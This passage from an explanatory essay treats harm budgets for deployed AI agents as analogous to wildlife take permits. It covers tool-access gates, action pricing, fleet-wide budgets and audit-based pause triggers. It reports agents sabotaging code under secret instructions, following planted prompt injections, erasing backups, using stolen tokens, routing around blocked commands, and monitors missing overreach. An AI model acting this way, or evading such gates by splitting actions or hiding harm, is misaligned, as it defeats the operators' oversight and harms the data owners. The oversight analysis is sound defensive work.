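| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| | 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| | 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| | No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 5% | 6.1% | 316 |
| | 10% | 8.2% | 332 |
| | 15% | 12.0% | 343 |
| | No limit | 30.0% | 435 |

The agent's actual violation rates were close to the targets. In both games the rate was slightly above the 5 percent target, but this amounts to about one extra violation per 100-step run, well within the bound. Aiming for the 15 percent target didn't reduce the agent's reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but reduced it by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*.

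These rates count only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the least harmful option available. If every option involves stealing something, the agent can steal without using any of its allowance, an exception that a take limit doesn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the violations, so the rates reflect any mistakes it made in recognizing them.

In a separate coding test, weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger agent that sometimes had secret instructions to sabotage it. The actual rates were again close to the targets, although the agent solved fewer problems than without oversight.

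Overman and Bayati also ran a simulation that resembles a wildlife survey. An agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species, which are common in summer and scarce in winter, and harms any animals in the squares it enters. They compared their adjustable method with a fixed penalty weight. Both harmed at least one animal on about 22.5 percent of steps, but the adjustable method earned more reward (70 compared with 62) and its harm rate varied much less between runs.

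However, the rate of harmful steps doesn't measure how many animals the agent harmed, because entering a square with one animal counts the same as entering a square with ten. In two sample journeys, the agent harmed 116 animals with the adjustable method (61 in summer and 55 in winter) and 107 with the fixed penalty (88 in summer and 19 in winter). Two journeys are too few to show which method is worse for the animals, but they do show that an agent can keep to its rate of harmful steps without reducing the number of animals harmed, which is what a take permit would limit.

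### Rates, totals and probabilities

A 2 percent limit on the rate of harm permits 20 harms in 1,000 actions and 20,000 in a million, while a limit of 20 total harms stays the same however many actions the agent takes. A 2 percent limit on per-action probability forbids any action with a higher chance of harm. Under the rate limit alone, an agent could take 980 harmless actions and 20 that are certain to do damage.

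A take limit is a total, so the one at Bitter Ridge doesn't grow if the turbines produce more electricity. An operator could turn a limit on an agent's rate of harm into a limit on total harm by also capping the number of actions. Without that cap, a company that halves its agents' rate of harm and gives them ten times as much work will cause five times as much harm.

The choice also depends on the harm. A rate may be fine for misfiled emails, which a business can correct. For deleting a live database, a limit on the probability of deletion for each action makes more sense, since one deletion could use up the whole budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to combine a total budget with a limit per action. A policy can meet a budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions, so the method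 uses the remaining budget and the remaining time to set the maximum harm allowed for the next action. In the simplest case, an agent with 10 units left and 100 actions to go could use up to 0.1 units on each. The actual method also adjusts this limit for the situation.

### Harm that nobody reports

Overman and Bayati's update rule accounts only for harm that someone has already observed. If an agent deletes the wrong record and nobody notices, the loss is recorded as 0 and λ falls, so the agent becomes slightly less careful after a mistake.

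Suppose the detection probability is 0.3, as in an intensive search for dead bats, and the target is 2 percent. The rule will hold the *observed* rate near 2 percent, which allows a true rate of about 6.7 percent. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reported losses mostly cancel out over time, but errors that are consistently in one direction don't. An operator who knew the detection probability could correct for the undercount by aiming for an observed rate of 0.6 percent. The correction would fail if the agent's mistakes shifted toward harms that are harder to detect.

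Late reports weaken the guarantee too. If every loss becomes known within D actions, the bound allows up to D extra harms. Anthropic found out about the false police tip after 72 days. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take 72,000 in that time, so the bound would allow up to 72,000 extra harms and would mean little until the agent had taken several million actions. This is a worst case, but it shows why monitoring for a harm budget needs to be prompt as well as thorough.

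The overseers can also miss harm. If they score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline, its penalty is tiny, and λ has to become very large before the agent avoids it. For example, if the harmful action is 5 points more useful and the overseers' scores differ by a total of only 0.5, λ must reach 10, which can take about 100 harms with η = 0.1. If the scores don't differ at all, no value of λ will stop the agent.

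Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If an agent had worked for a year without incident, its λ would be at or near the minimum. If the agent then erased the only copy of a company's data, λ would rise by at most η.

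## Can a harm budget be enforced on agents as they act?

An operator can also enforce a harm budget from outside the agent, with a program that controls access to the agent's tools. When the agent tries to delete a record or send a payment, the program allows or blocks the request. The program holds the passwords for those tools, so the agent can't use them without it. The operator doesn't have to retrain the agent or trust it to track how much of the budget it has used.

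The simplest gates count actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In one example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. The gate therefore keeps running totals of the agent's tool calls, its changes to data and the amount of text it processes. It intervenes when a total passes the 95th percentile for similar past tasks.

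In the hardest of four tests, this cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 percent. But the thresholds are not firm limits, because when the agent passes one, it has to reconsider its next action and the threshold rises by half. After six such warnings, the threshold would be more than 11 times its original level. A count also doesn't reflect how serious each action is, so a harm budget needs some way to weight more serious actions more heavily.

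### Putting a price on each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows a method from insurance, where a company sets aside a cautious reserve for each risk it takes on. Chen's gate sorts every action into one of seven classes, each with a fixed safe default that takes effect if the budget can't cover the action.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Listing a database's tables | Do it as requested |
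| Adding data | Appending a log entry | Do it as requested |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon below a fixed cap | Do it as requested |
| Changing data | Updating a customer's address | Record the proposed change without making it |
| Destroying data | Dropping (deleting) a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issuing a refund above the cap | Draft it for human approval |
| Outside commitment | Emailing a customer | Refer it to a human |

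Actions in the first three classes use none of the budget. For the other four, the amount deducted is a cautious estimate of how much more the company would lose from the action than from its safe default. The default plays the same role as the baseline in an impact measure, but the operator chooses it in advance for each class.

The gate first sets how much of the harm budget an action will use. If enough budget remains, the gate deducts that amount and issues a permission valid only for that action. Just before the action runs, it checks that nothing relevant has changed since the amount was set. For example, an agent with a budget of 1,000 could make a change that uses 125, leaving 875 even if the change does no damage. If the agent then tried to drop a table, which would use 1,000, the gate would only log the proposal.

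The budget limits actual losses only if the prices are high enough. Let L(s) be the extra loss from action s, c(s) its price, and α(s) the chance that the loss exceeds the price. The chance that *any* loss exceeds its price is at most the sum of these chances, so:

P(total loss never exceeds total price) ≥ 1 − Σ α(s)

To be 95 percent sure that none of 100 actions does more harm than estimated, an operator could allow each estimate a 0.05 percent chance of being too low. Setting such an estimate from past records, without assuming how losses are distributed, takes records of about 2,000 similar actions. That may be feasible for refunds, but few companies have that many records of dropped database tables.

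An agent could try to avoid a high price by dividing a large action into small ones. Chen's answer is to price refunds to the same customer by their running total. If E is the total so far and e is the next refund, then:

price = F(E + e) − F(E), where F(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0)

Refunds totaling $500 cost 675 whether the agent makes one or ten, because the intermediate terms cancel when the prices are added up. Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves this result more generally for actions that share one account. The result doesn't hold across separate accounts, so someone has to decide which actions should share one.

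### How much budget did different tasks need?

Chen tried the gate in four settings. In three of them, it processed recorded requests that agents had made earlier, and in the fourth, a scripted simulation of customer refunds. Chen then measured the budget at which the gate let through half of the requested actions, weighting riskier ones more heavily in some settings:

| Setting | Material | Budget to let through half |
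|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 scripted scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 public records of agent tasks | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 public records of agent tasks | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded attempts by three models | 6,457 |

The database work needed 22 times as much budget as the refunds. Chen attributes the ranking of the settings to how hard the worst actions in each are to reverse. This is plausible, but the spread also depends on the prices, which came from Chen's own loss models. Dropping a table cost about 6,400, while a cap limited the cost of the most expensive refund. Still, the figures suggest that one standard budget for every kind of agent would be far too loose for some and unworkable for others.

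In the refund simulation, pricing worked better than a simple cap on each action. The cap let through 75 percent of the weighted actions, with an average loss of $287, while pricing with a budget of 700 let through 77 percent, with an average loss of $147. The losses included the cost of wrongly turning customers away, so refusing everything would not have scored well.

In the database results, raising the budget by four percent quadrupled the average loss. With a budget of 6,250, no agent destroyed data and the average loss was $227. With 6,500, agents destroyed data in 53 percent of attempts and the average loss was $947, close to the roughly $1,075 lost with no gate. The gate's weakness is that it doesn't judge whether dropping a table is a good idea, so it lets an agent drop one whenever the budget covers it.

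Chen also ran a live test in which GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 worked on a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up rows that someone had marked as stale. Without the gate, mistakes caused losses of $1,350 and $700. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented these losses in all 30 runs. This result was almost guaranteed, because the harmful actions cost far more than 500.

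The models behaved differently at a budget of 6,500, which was enough to drop the table. Both GPT models dropped it in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped it in two and never requested to in the other three. At the low budget, the models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further priced requests after their first refusal. GPT-5.4 mini made the most on one task and the fewest on the other. Five runs per model are too few for a ranking, as Chen acknowledges, but they suggest that an operator can't reuse a budget for a new model without testing it.

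A gate controls only the tools behind it. For example, the Claude model that found working access tokens in a government property map got its access from a source its operator had never put behind a gate. Chen's design does not cover stolen credentials, so other security measures would have to.

### One budget for a whole fleet

Even if every agent stays within its own limit, a company's agents can do too much harm together, much as the harm allowed by small wildlife authorizations can add up. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each action against a running total shared by all the agents. The total counts the loss expected to remain after refunds, repairs and other recovery. If an action would push the total over the company's budget, the gate refuses it or refers it to a human.

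The name comes from *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which proposed an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call has a score between 0 and 1, and an agent must pause for human permission once its total reaches a limit set by the commander. A group of agents also has a collective limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their version in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 a day. When a purchase goes wrong or is no longer needed, the company recovers an average of 75 percent of its value, so the average loss is 25 percent. The gate instead charges the 95th-percentile loss, which is 52 percent of the purchase value.

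A $15,000 purchase therefore costs 0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800 of the budget, and 32 such purchases nearly use it up. Together they are worth $480,000, and the average loss on them is 0.25 × $480,000 = $120,000. This is 0.48 of the company's tolerance, and the same ratio holds for purchases of any size:

realized loss ÷ budget = 0.25 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.48

So a full budget leads to only about half the tolerated loss. The gate allows for bad luck on every purchase, but if the purchases are independent, good luck on some offsets bad luck on others. With 32 purchases, the total would usually be within about $25,000 of the average.

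The simulated day also includes an alert about rising prices, which makes every agent want to buy at once. From the simulation's settings, the fleet would make roughly 25 purchases on an ordinary day and another 125 during the alert. With only individual limits, all 300 simulated runs exceeded the tolerated loss, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget, none did:

| Agents | Loss with individual limits only | Loss with a shared budget |
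|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 of tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 |

The middle column grows mostly because each agent adds about $12,000 of loss while the tolerance stays at $250,000. The factor of 48 is not a forecast, since a company with 1,000 purchasing agents could probably bear a larger loss than one with 50. But limits on individual agents don't limit the total loss if the company can keep adding agents.

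Dividing the $250,000 equally among the agents would also cap the total, but each would get only $5,000. That isn't enough for one $15,000 purchase, and most of the fleet's budget might go unused. A shared account lets whichever agent needs the money use it.

### Why the gate has to charge in advance

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses appeared instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses took 50 steps to appear (a twentieth of the simulated day), it was 2.2 times the tolerance, barely better than with no shared control. By the time the circuit breaker tripped, the agents had made most of the purchases.

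Halting activity once the harm limit is reached worked for Hawaii's swordfish fishery, which had observers on every trip, but AI agents can do much more before anyone counts the damage.

Agents that share a budget can exceed it even if each one checks it first, because several may check at the same moment. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogs 63 incidents of agents overspending on computing, includes a small experiment on this. Three agents shared a cap of 60 units, and each needed 23. Each agent saw that there was room and went ahead, so together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 runs. It never happened when the agents had to reserve their shares one at a time before starting.

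The gate for the purchasing agents reserves the charge, confirms it if the purchase goes through and cancels it otherwise. It also checks the budgets of the agent, its team and the whole company before approving a purchase. The accounting took a few millionths of a second on one computer, although a real system would also have to save its records and coordinate between machines.

### The cost in refused work

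The shared budget let through all the ordinary purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of those during it. The gate then refused most purchases, including ordinary ones, until the budget reset. In this example, buying was a sensible response to the alert, so refusing 86 percent of the orders could have cost the company a lot of money. The simulation counted refused purchases but not any money the company lost by missing them.

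A full budget produces only 0.48 of the tolerated loss on average, but doubling the budget would raise that to 0.96, leaving little room for above-average losses. In the simulation, a doubled budget led to excessive losses in 33 percent of runs.

Two other measures can recover some of the refused work. In one test, a single team used up the shared budget, and another team could do only 48 percent of its work. Capping the first team at 60 percent of the budget raised this to 89 percent. In another test, humans could approve up to 50 extra purchases per day. This restored 93 percent of the work after the alert and added $75,000 of risk, which the company recorded separately as approved. The approvals need a limit too, or people may start to grant them automatically.

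### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The gate needs an estimate of how much of a loss can be recovered before it can deduct the remainder from the budget. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those an agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. *POLAR* (2026) uses a similar distinction to score actions, giving full credit for an exact reversal, less for compensation, depending on what is lost, and none for an irreversible action.

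Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published a more detailed scheme in November. They also assigned draft classes to 536 tools that agents use to work with files, databases, web browsers and other services:

| Class | Meaning | May the agent act alone? | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Yes | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Yes, but it must report the action | 31 |
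| R2 | A known further step makes up for the action at a limited cost | Only within a pre-approved budget; otherwise it must ask | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a human or unlimited effort | No, it must ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can undo or make up for it | Never | 115 |

Any tool that the scheme doesn't recognize goes in R4, which works like the default ban in wildlife law.

Only R2 uses a budget, so the budget would cover 18 of the 536 tools. Waghmare and Sufi would require a human decision for irreversible actions, whereas Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would let agents take some of them as long as the total stays within the limit. Requiring a human decision seems right for erasing a live database, but it would also mean asking a human before every ordinary email to an outsider, because emails count as irreversible once an outsider has received them.

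The classes are still uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI model's help and agreed with the draft class for only 75. In most of the disagreements, Sufi put the tool in a higher class, often because an outsider might see the change or recovery might need someone else. Such disagreements can determine whether an action uses little of the budget or is forbidden.

The right class for an action can also depend on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box, but in the version of Safari they tested, the text was lost. In the PocketOS case, a gate that checked only whether a backup existed would have deducted far too little from the budget, because the agent erased the backup too.

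Undoing an action can also cause harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and someone else then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work, in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept that work, but left the decision to a human when both edits were on the same line. The amount deducted from the harm budget for a reversible action should therefore include the chance that someone builds on the result before anyone notices the mistake.

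### When the prices are wrong

It is safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in, because charges that are too low can go unnoticed. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 percent of runs, about the same as when they doubled the budget. The gate gave no warning because its own records showed everything within the limit. When they quadrupled the charges, the agents completed only 5 percent of the work by value, which an operator would quickly notice.

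Dishonest labels can defeat the accounting in the same way as deductions that are set too low. If someone presents an action as easier to recover from than it is, the gate will deduct too little from the budget. The proposed gate therefore assigns the label itself and, when several are plausible, uses the one with the largest deduction. That protection still depends on whoever wrote the tool descriptions.

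The 95th percentile is also a poor measure of rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4 percent chance of destroying data worth $1 million and otherwise does no harm. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an agent could take it 25 times without using any of its budget, even though the company's expected loss would be $1 million. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their measure has known flaws and say that the budget would also work with others.

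One alternative is to charge the budget for the average of the worst outcomes. In this example, the worst 5 percent average $800,000. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this type. Before each step, its system generates several possible results of the action, averages the harm from the worst ones with the most weight on the very worst, and checks whether that average fits in the remaining budget.

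In one test, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against a Llama 3 70B agent 14 percent of the time with this system and 45.5 percent of the time without it. These rates measure security, so they don't show whether total harm stayed within the budget. The method can also miss a disaster that is too rare to appear in the sampled results.

Insurers might set charges differently. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses a record of the agent's steps to estimate the average insurable loss. By its rule, a safeguard is worth having if it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. The rule could help an operator decide which precautions are practicable, but it covers only losses an insurer would pay for.

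A single total also requires a common unit, and it is hard to say how many hours of downtime equal one leaked medical record. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest keeping separate budgets for money, data and other kinds of harm where no fair conversion exists, although they didn't test this. The Columbia survey's authorization similarly sets separate limits in its 26 rows, so an unused allowance for dolphins can't be applied to whales.

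### When agents make the same mistake

The purchasing example assumed that losses were independent. In another test, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler reduced recovery for everyone during the alert, so the company recovered an average of 25 percent instead of 75. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs, even though the gate had enforced the budget correctly. With 32 purchases of $15,000 each, losses exceed the tolerance if at least 18 are affected and reach $360,000 if all are.

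In 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests, real agents given the same task tended to take the same external action, such as paying, deleting or sending something. Some of this agreement is expected, because agents that are all asked to cancel an order should all cancel it. There is stronger evidence from agents that were working on different tasks when they encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84 percent of them took the same external action, and the figure was at least 48 percent for each of the 35 instructions studied. These records show that agents' actions are correlated, but they don't measure how correlated the resulting losses are.

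Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much a large group helps. Suppose N agents each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the group's average error is:

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

As the group grows, the independent part of the agents' average error shrinks, but the part they share doesn't. With 100 agents whose errors are independent, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one agent's. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.4, it is 64 percent of one agent's.

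Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading decisions. They removed the part of each trade that responded to a gap between the market price and the true value, and found that the rest was correlated across models, more strongly among more capable ones. Averaging over such models would leave at least about half the variance of a single model, however many were used.

Agents can act alike without causing harm. In the simulated market, agents with accurate information moved prices closer to the true value. But when all of them read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, a market of only these agents had pricing errors five to seven times as large as those in a market of random traders.

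Using different models helps only a little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model carried as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure was 2.2 for a group of ten as correlated as different models were found to be. Prompting agents to behave differently may not help much either, since *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models were much worse than people at choosing different actions when they had a reason to. An operator can't assume that errors will cancel out across a fleet of similar agents, as forecasting errors tend to across separate wind farms.

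The gate could raise its prices when it detects many agents attempting the same action. In the purchasing simulation, this worked only when detection was almost immediate. When the gate took 5 steps to detect a 50-step burst, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 percent of runs. With a 10-step delay, it did no better than a gate with fixed prices.

A more cautious gate would always charge purchases against the budget as if a shared shock were happening. But even if it charged just the average loss during such a shock, 75 percent of the purchase value, the fleet could make only 22 purchases of $15,000 a day, fewer than it makes on an ordinary day without an alert.

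## How would a harm limit for a deployed agent be calculated and checked?

An invented company can show the arithmetic. It runs AI agents that edit customer records, for example by correcting addresses, merging duplicates and closing old accounts. Its harm budget covers one kind of harm: a record that an agent deletes outside the request and that nobody restores within a day. The company may cause 40 of these deletions a month. (The company and all its numbers are made up, but the detection rates quoted for real monitors and reviewers come from published tests.)

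The budget counts records, so an agent that deletes 50 records in one task would use more than a month's allowance. The company's software therefore requires a person to confirm before any task can delete a second record. This also helps satisfy the calculation's assumption that deletions happen one at a time and independently.

### How much work does the limit allow?

In a pilot, the agents complete 20,000 tasks. Auditors compare the database before and after, check each missing record against the request, and find 6 that should still be there. The company's trials suggest that its audits catch 60 percent of such deletions. The simplest estimate is:

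Deletions in the pilot = 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10

Rate = 10 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0005 per task

Tasks allowed = 40 ÷ 0.0005 = 80,000 a month

With 80,000 tasks, the agents would delete an average of 40 records a month and would exceed the limit by chance in about 46 percent of months. The estimated deletion rate could also be wrong, since it is based on only 6 deletions.

A more cautious company would use an upper bound on the rate. The 80 percent upper bound is the rate at which a pilot of this size would find more than 6 deletions 80 percent of the time. When events are rare and independent, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number found is μ, then:

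P(6 or fewer found) = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + ... + μ⁶/6!)

This comes to 20 percent when μ is 9.08. The remaining steps are the same as before:

Deletions = 9.08 ÷ 0.6 = 15.13

Rate = 15.13 ÷ 20,000 = 0.000756 per task

Tasks allowed = 40 ÷ 0.000756 = about 52,900 a month

If the simple estimate is right, 52,900 tasks will cause about 26 deletions, and the chance of more than 40 deletions in a month will be below 1 percent.

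The choice of 80 percent has a precedent in eagle permits. In U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Updated Collision Risk Model Priors for Estimating Eagle Fatalities* (2021), the agency kept the 80th percentile of predicted deaths for golden eagles but moved to the 60th for bald eagles, whose numbers were growing. The company could similarly choose a bound according to how much an error would matter:

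| Estimate of the rate | Deletions per 10,000 tasks | Tasks allowed a month |
|---|---|---|
| Simple estimate | 5.0 | 80,000 |
| 60% upper bound | 6.1 | 65,400 |
| 80% upper bound | 7.6 | 52,900 |
| 95% upper bound | 9.9 | 40,500 |

The company's limit stays at 40 whatever the forecast, unlike a wind farm's limit for eagles. Poor data therefore reduce the amount of work the company can do, which gives it a reason to collect more data. A pilot ten times as large with the same rate would raise the allowance under the 80 percent bound from 52,900 tasks to about 71,000. But the larger pilot would delete about 100 records, so the company would have to spread it over at least three months to stay within the limit.

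### How much do audits and monitors catch?

Everything so far depends on the 60 percent detection rate. The company can measure it much as wind farms do when they plant carcasses and count how many the searchers find. Staff delete 50 records on purpose in a copy of the database, and auditors who don't know which ones find 30. With only 50 planted deletions, the true rate could be from about 46 to 72 percent.

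Detection rates can vary greatly in published tests of coding agents. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each risky command, or it can run in "auto mode", where an AI classifier decides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

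The testers worked in a practice environment, and people might be more careful with their own data. Still, the drop over the session suggests that a reviewer who approves hundreds of routine edits a day is poor at spotting the rare bad one.

Auto mode did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The test also left out any overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

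The same system missed far more unsafe actions on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's intention was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the unsafe actions that followed. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which auto mode lets through without checking, but it also missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17 and 81 percent to a difference in workloads. This seems right, and it means that the company can't use a detection rate from someone else's test.

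OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it refused 90.3 percent of overreaching actions. They used synthetic cases because OpenAI's traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In a separate test with planted instructions, the reviewer caught 99.3 percent of attacks involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads, but only 90.2 percent once the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them too minor to block, and that researchers often agreed with those ratings. That may be reasonable for a reviewer deciding what to block, but an audit for a harm budget has to count the minor deletions too.

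Detection can depend heavily on what the reviewer sees. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then shows an AI reviewer what changed. Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a harmless version. It blocked the command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and 1.0 percent of the harmless ones. A reviewer that saw the request, the command and the history, but not the effects, blocked 8.8 percent of each. The invented company's auditors are therefore right to compare copies of the database instead of reading the agents' commands.

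Most of these systems block actions before they run, whereas the company's limit counts the deletions that get past a block. The audits' detection rate has to be measured on those deletions, which may be the hardest to recognize. In the study with paid testers, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or about 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent overall. An audit that used the same AI model as the blocker would probably miss even more of what the blocker missed.

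### When should the agents stop?

If audits catch 60 percent of deletions on average and the limit is 40, the agents could be paused at the 24th detected deletion, since 24 is 60 percent of 40. However, there would be a 43 percent chance that they had already passed the limit, because audits sometimes catch fewer than 60 percent by chance.

The company wants to be at least 95 percent sure of staying within the limit. Suppose it pauses as soon as the audits catch deletion number x. The agents exceed the limit only if they make a 41st deletion before the pause, which means that the audits caught at most x − 1 of the first 40. The chance of this is:

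P(at most x − 1 caught) = Σ [40! ÷ (k!(40 − k)!)] × 0.6^k × 0.4^(40 − k)

The sum runs from k = 0 to x − 1. It gives 7.4 percent for a pause at the 20th detected deletion and 3.9 percent for a pause at the 19th, so the company has to pause at the 19th. Unlike the wildlife method for unseen deaths, this calculation needs no prior. It is valid no matter how often the agents delete records, as long as the audits catch each deletion immediately and independently.

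A company with other detection rates would have to pause at very different points. The table shows what would happen if its audits performed like the reviewers in the published tests:

| Detection rate | Simple scaling | Pause at detected deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (paid human testers) | 5.4 | 2nd |
| 19% (auto mode, ambiguous tasks) | 7.6 | 4th |
| 60% (the invented company) | 24 | 19th |
| 83% (auto mode, real overreach) | 33.2 | 29th |
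| 89% (auto mode, study with testers) | 35.6 | 32nd |

If its audits were no better than the paid testers, the company would have to stop in about seven months out of eight, even if its agents did only 52,900 tasks and deleted records at the rate the pilot suggested. Better audits would let the company do more tasks under the same limit.

Even with 60 percent detection, pauses would be fairly common. At 52,900 tasks a month and the pilot's rate, the audits would catch about 16 deletions in an average month, and they would reach the 19 that trigger a pause in about one month in four. At 80,000 tasks a month, they would trigger a pause in almost nine months out of ten. A company that wanted to pause only once in 20 months would have to plan for about 41,000 tasks a month.

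An error in the estimated detection rate matters more than bad luck. If the audits catch only 46 percent of deletions, the low end of the range estimated from the 50 planted deletions, agents on course to pass 40 deletions have about an even chance of doing so before the 19th detection. To be safe, the company could calculate the pause from the low end, which would move it to the 13th detection. Planting 500 deletions and finding 300 would narrow the range enough for the pause to come at the 17th instead.

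Slow audits also reduce the margin. If the results arrive a week late, the agents delete about 9 more records during that week, at the 80 percent upper bound on the rate. To leave room for those 9, the company has to stay within 31 deletions instead of 40, so it pauses the agents at the 14th detected deletion instead of the 19th.

The one-day allowance for restoring records would cause a similar delay if the auditors waited to see whether each record was restored before counting its deletion. They should instead count each wrongful deletion as soon as they find it and remove it from the count if someone restores the record in time.

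### Warnings, pauses and reports

A pause at the 19th deletion is abrupt, so the company also needs an earlier warning. If the pilot's rate is right, the audits should catch about 5 deletions every ten days. They would catch 10 or more only about 4 percent of the time, so 10 is a reasonable warning level. Checking the count three times a month would cause a false alarm in about one month in eight.

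| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 detected deletions in ten days | A person confirms every deletion, and auditors look for a common cause |
| Pause | 19 detected deletions in 30 days | Software withdraws the agents' permission to delete |
| Report | Any pause | Within a day, the company sends its figures to whoever set the limit |

The company can let the agents keep correcting addresses during the pause. But it should define a deletion by its effect, because an agent that can't delete a record may still be able to blank out every field. Ji and colleagues saw agents edit files directly when the expected command was unavailable. This was common in their cleanup tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the unsafe actions.

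Software teams already use pauses like this to keep services reliable. An error budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed over a period. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team halts nearly all changes to a service that has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks. Google presents the halt as a chance to work on reliability, not as a punishment. This seems a good model for a harm budget, since a team that expects punishment has a reason to look less carefully for harm.

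The four-week window also moves forward every day. If the limit instead reset each calendar month, the invented company's agents could delete 40 records on June 30 and another 40 on July 1. The moving window prevents this because it counts both days together.

Restarting is easier to justify when someone has found and fixed the cause. In an example from Google Cloud, engineers who still can't explain an outage after a week pause new features until the outage drops out of the 30-day window. The company could likewise restore the agents' permission early only if it can show what went wrong.

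Dalthorp and Huso propose a test, called a reversion trigger, for deciding when to lift a restriction. A wind farm with a low rate of harm while its turbines are slowed might exceed its limit if it speeds them up again, so the rate under the restriction has to be below the permitted rate multiplied by the share of harm that remains under the restriction. Suppose that confirming every deletion halves the company's wrongful deletions. Before it drops the confirmations, the company needs good evidence that its agents cause fewer than 20 wrongful deletions a month while the confirmations are in place. Using an 80 percent upper bound again, that means catching no more than 8 in a month of 52,900 tasks.

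Blocked attempts can give an earlier warning than completed deletions. If a blocker stops 89 percent of wrongful deletions, it blocks about eight for each one that gets through, so a rise in the rate shows up sooner. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already has to stop and wait for a person after 3 blocked attempts in a row or 20 in a session, and the session ends if nobody is there to ask. Blocked attempts would not be useful as a measure of harm, however, because the deletions that get through may have different causes.

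The report should include the number of tasks, the number of deletions found, the latest detection trial, and the estimated total with its range. Without the detection trial, a reader could not tell a month with few deletions from a month with weak audits.

### What if the model, the tools or the users change?

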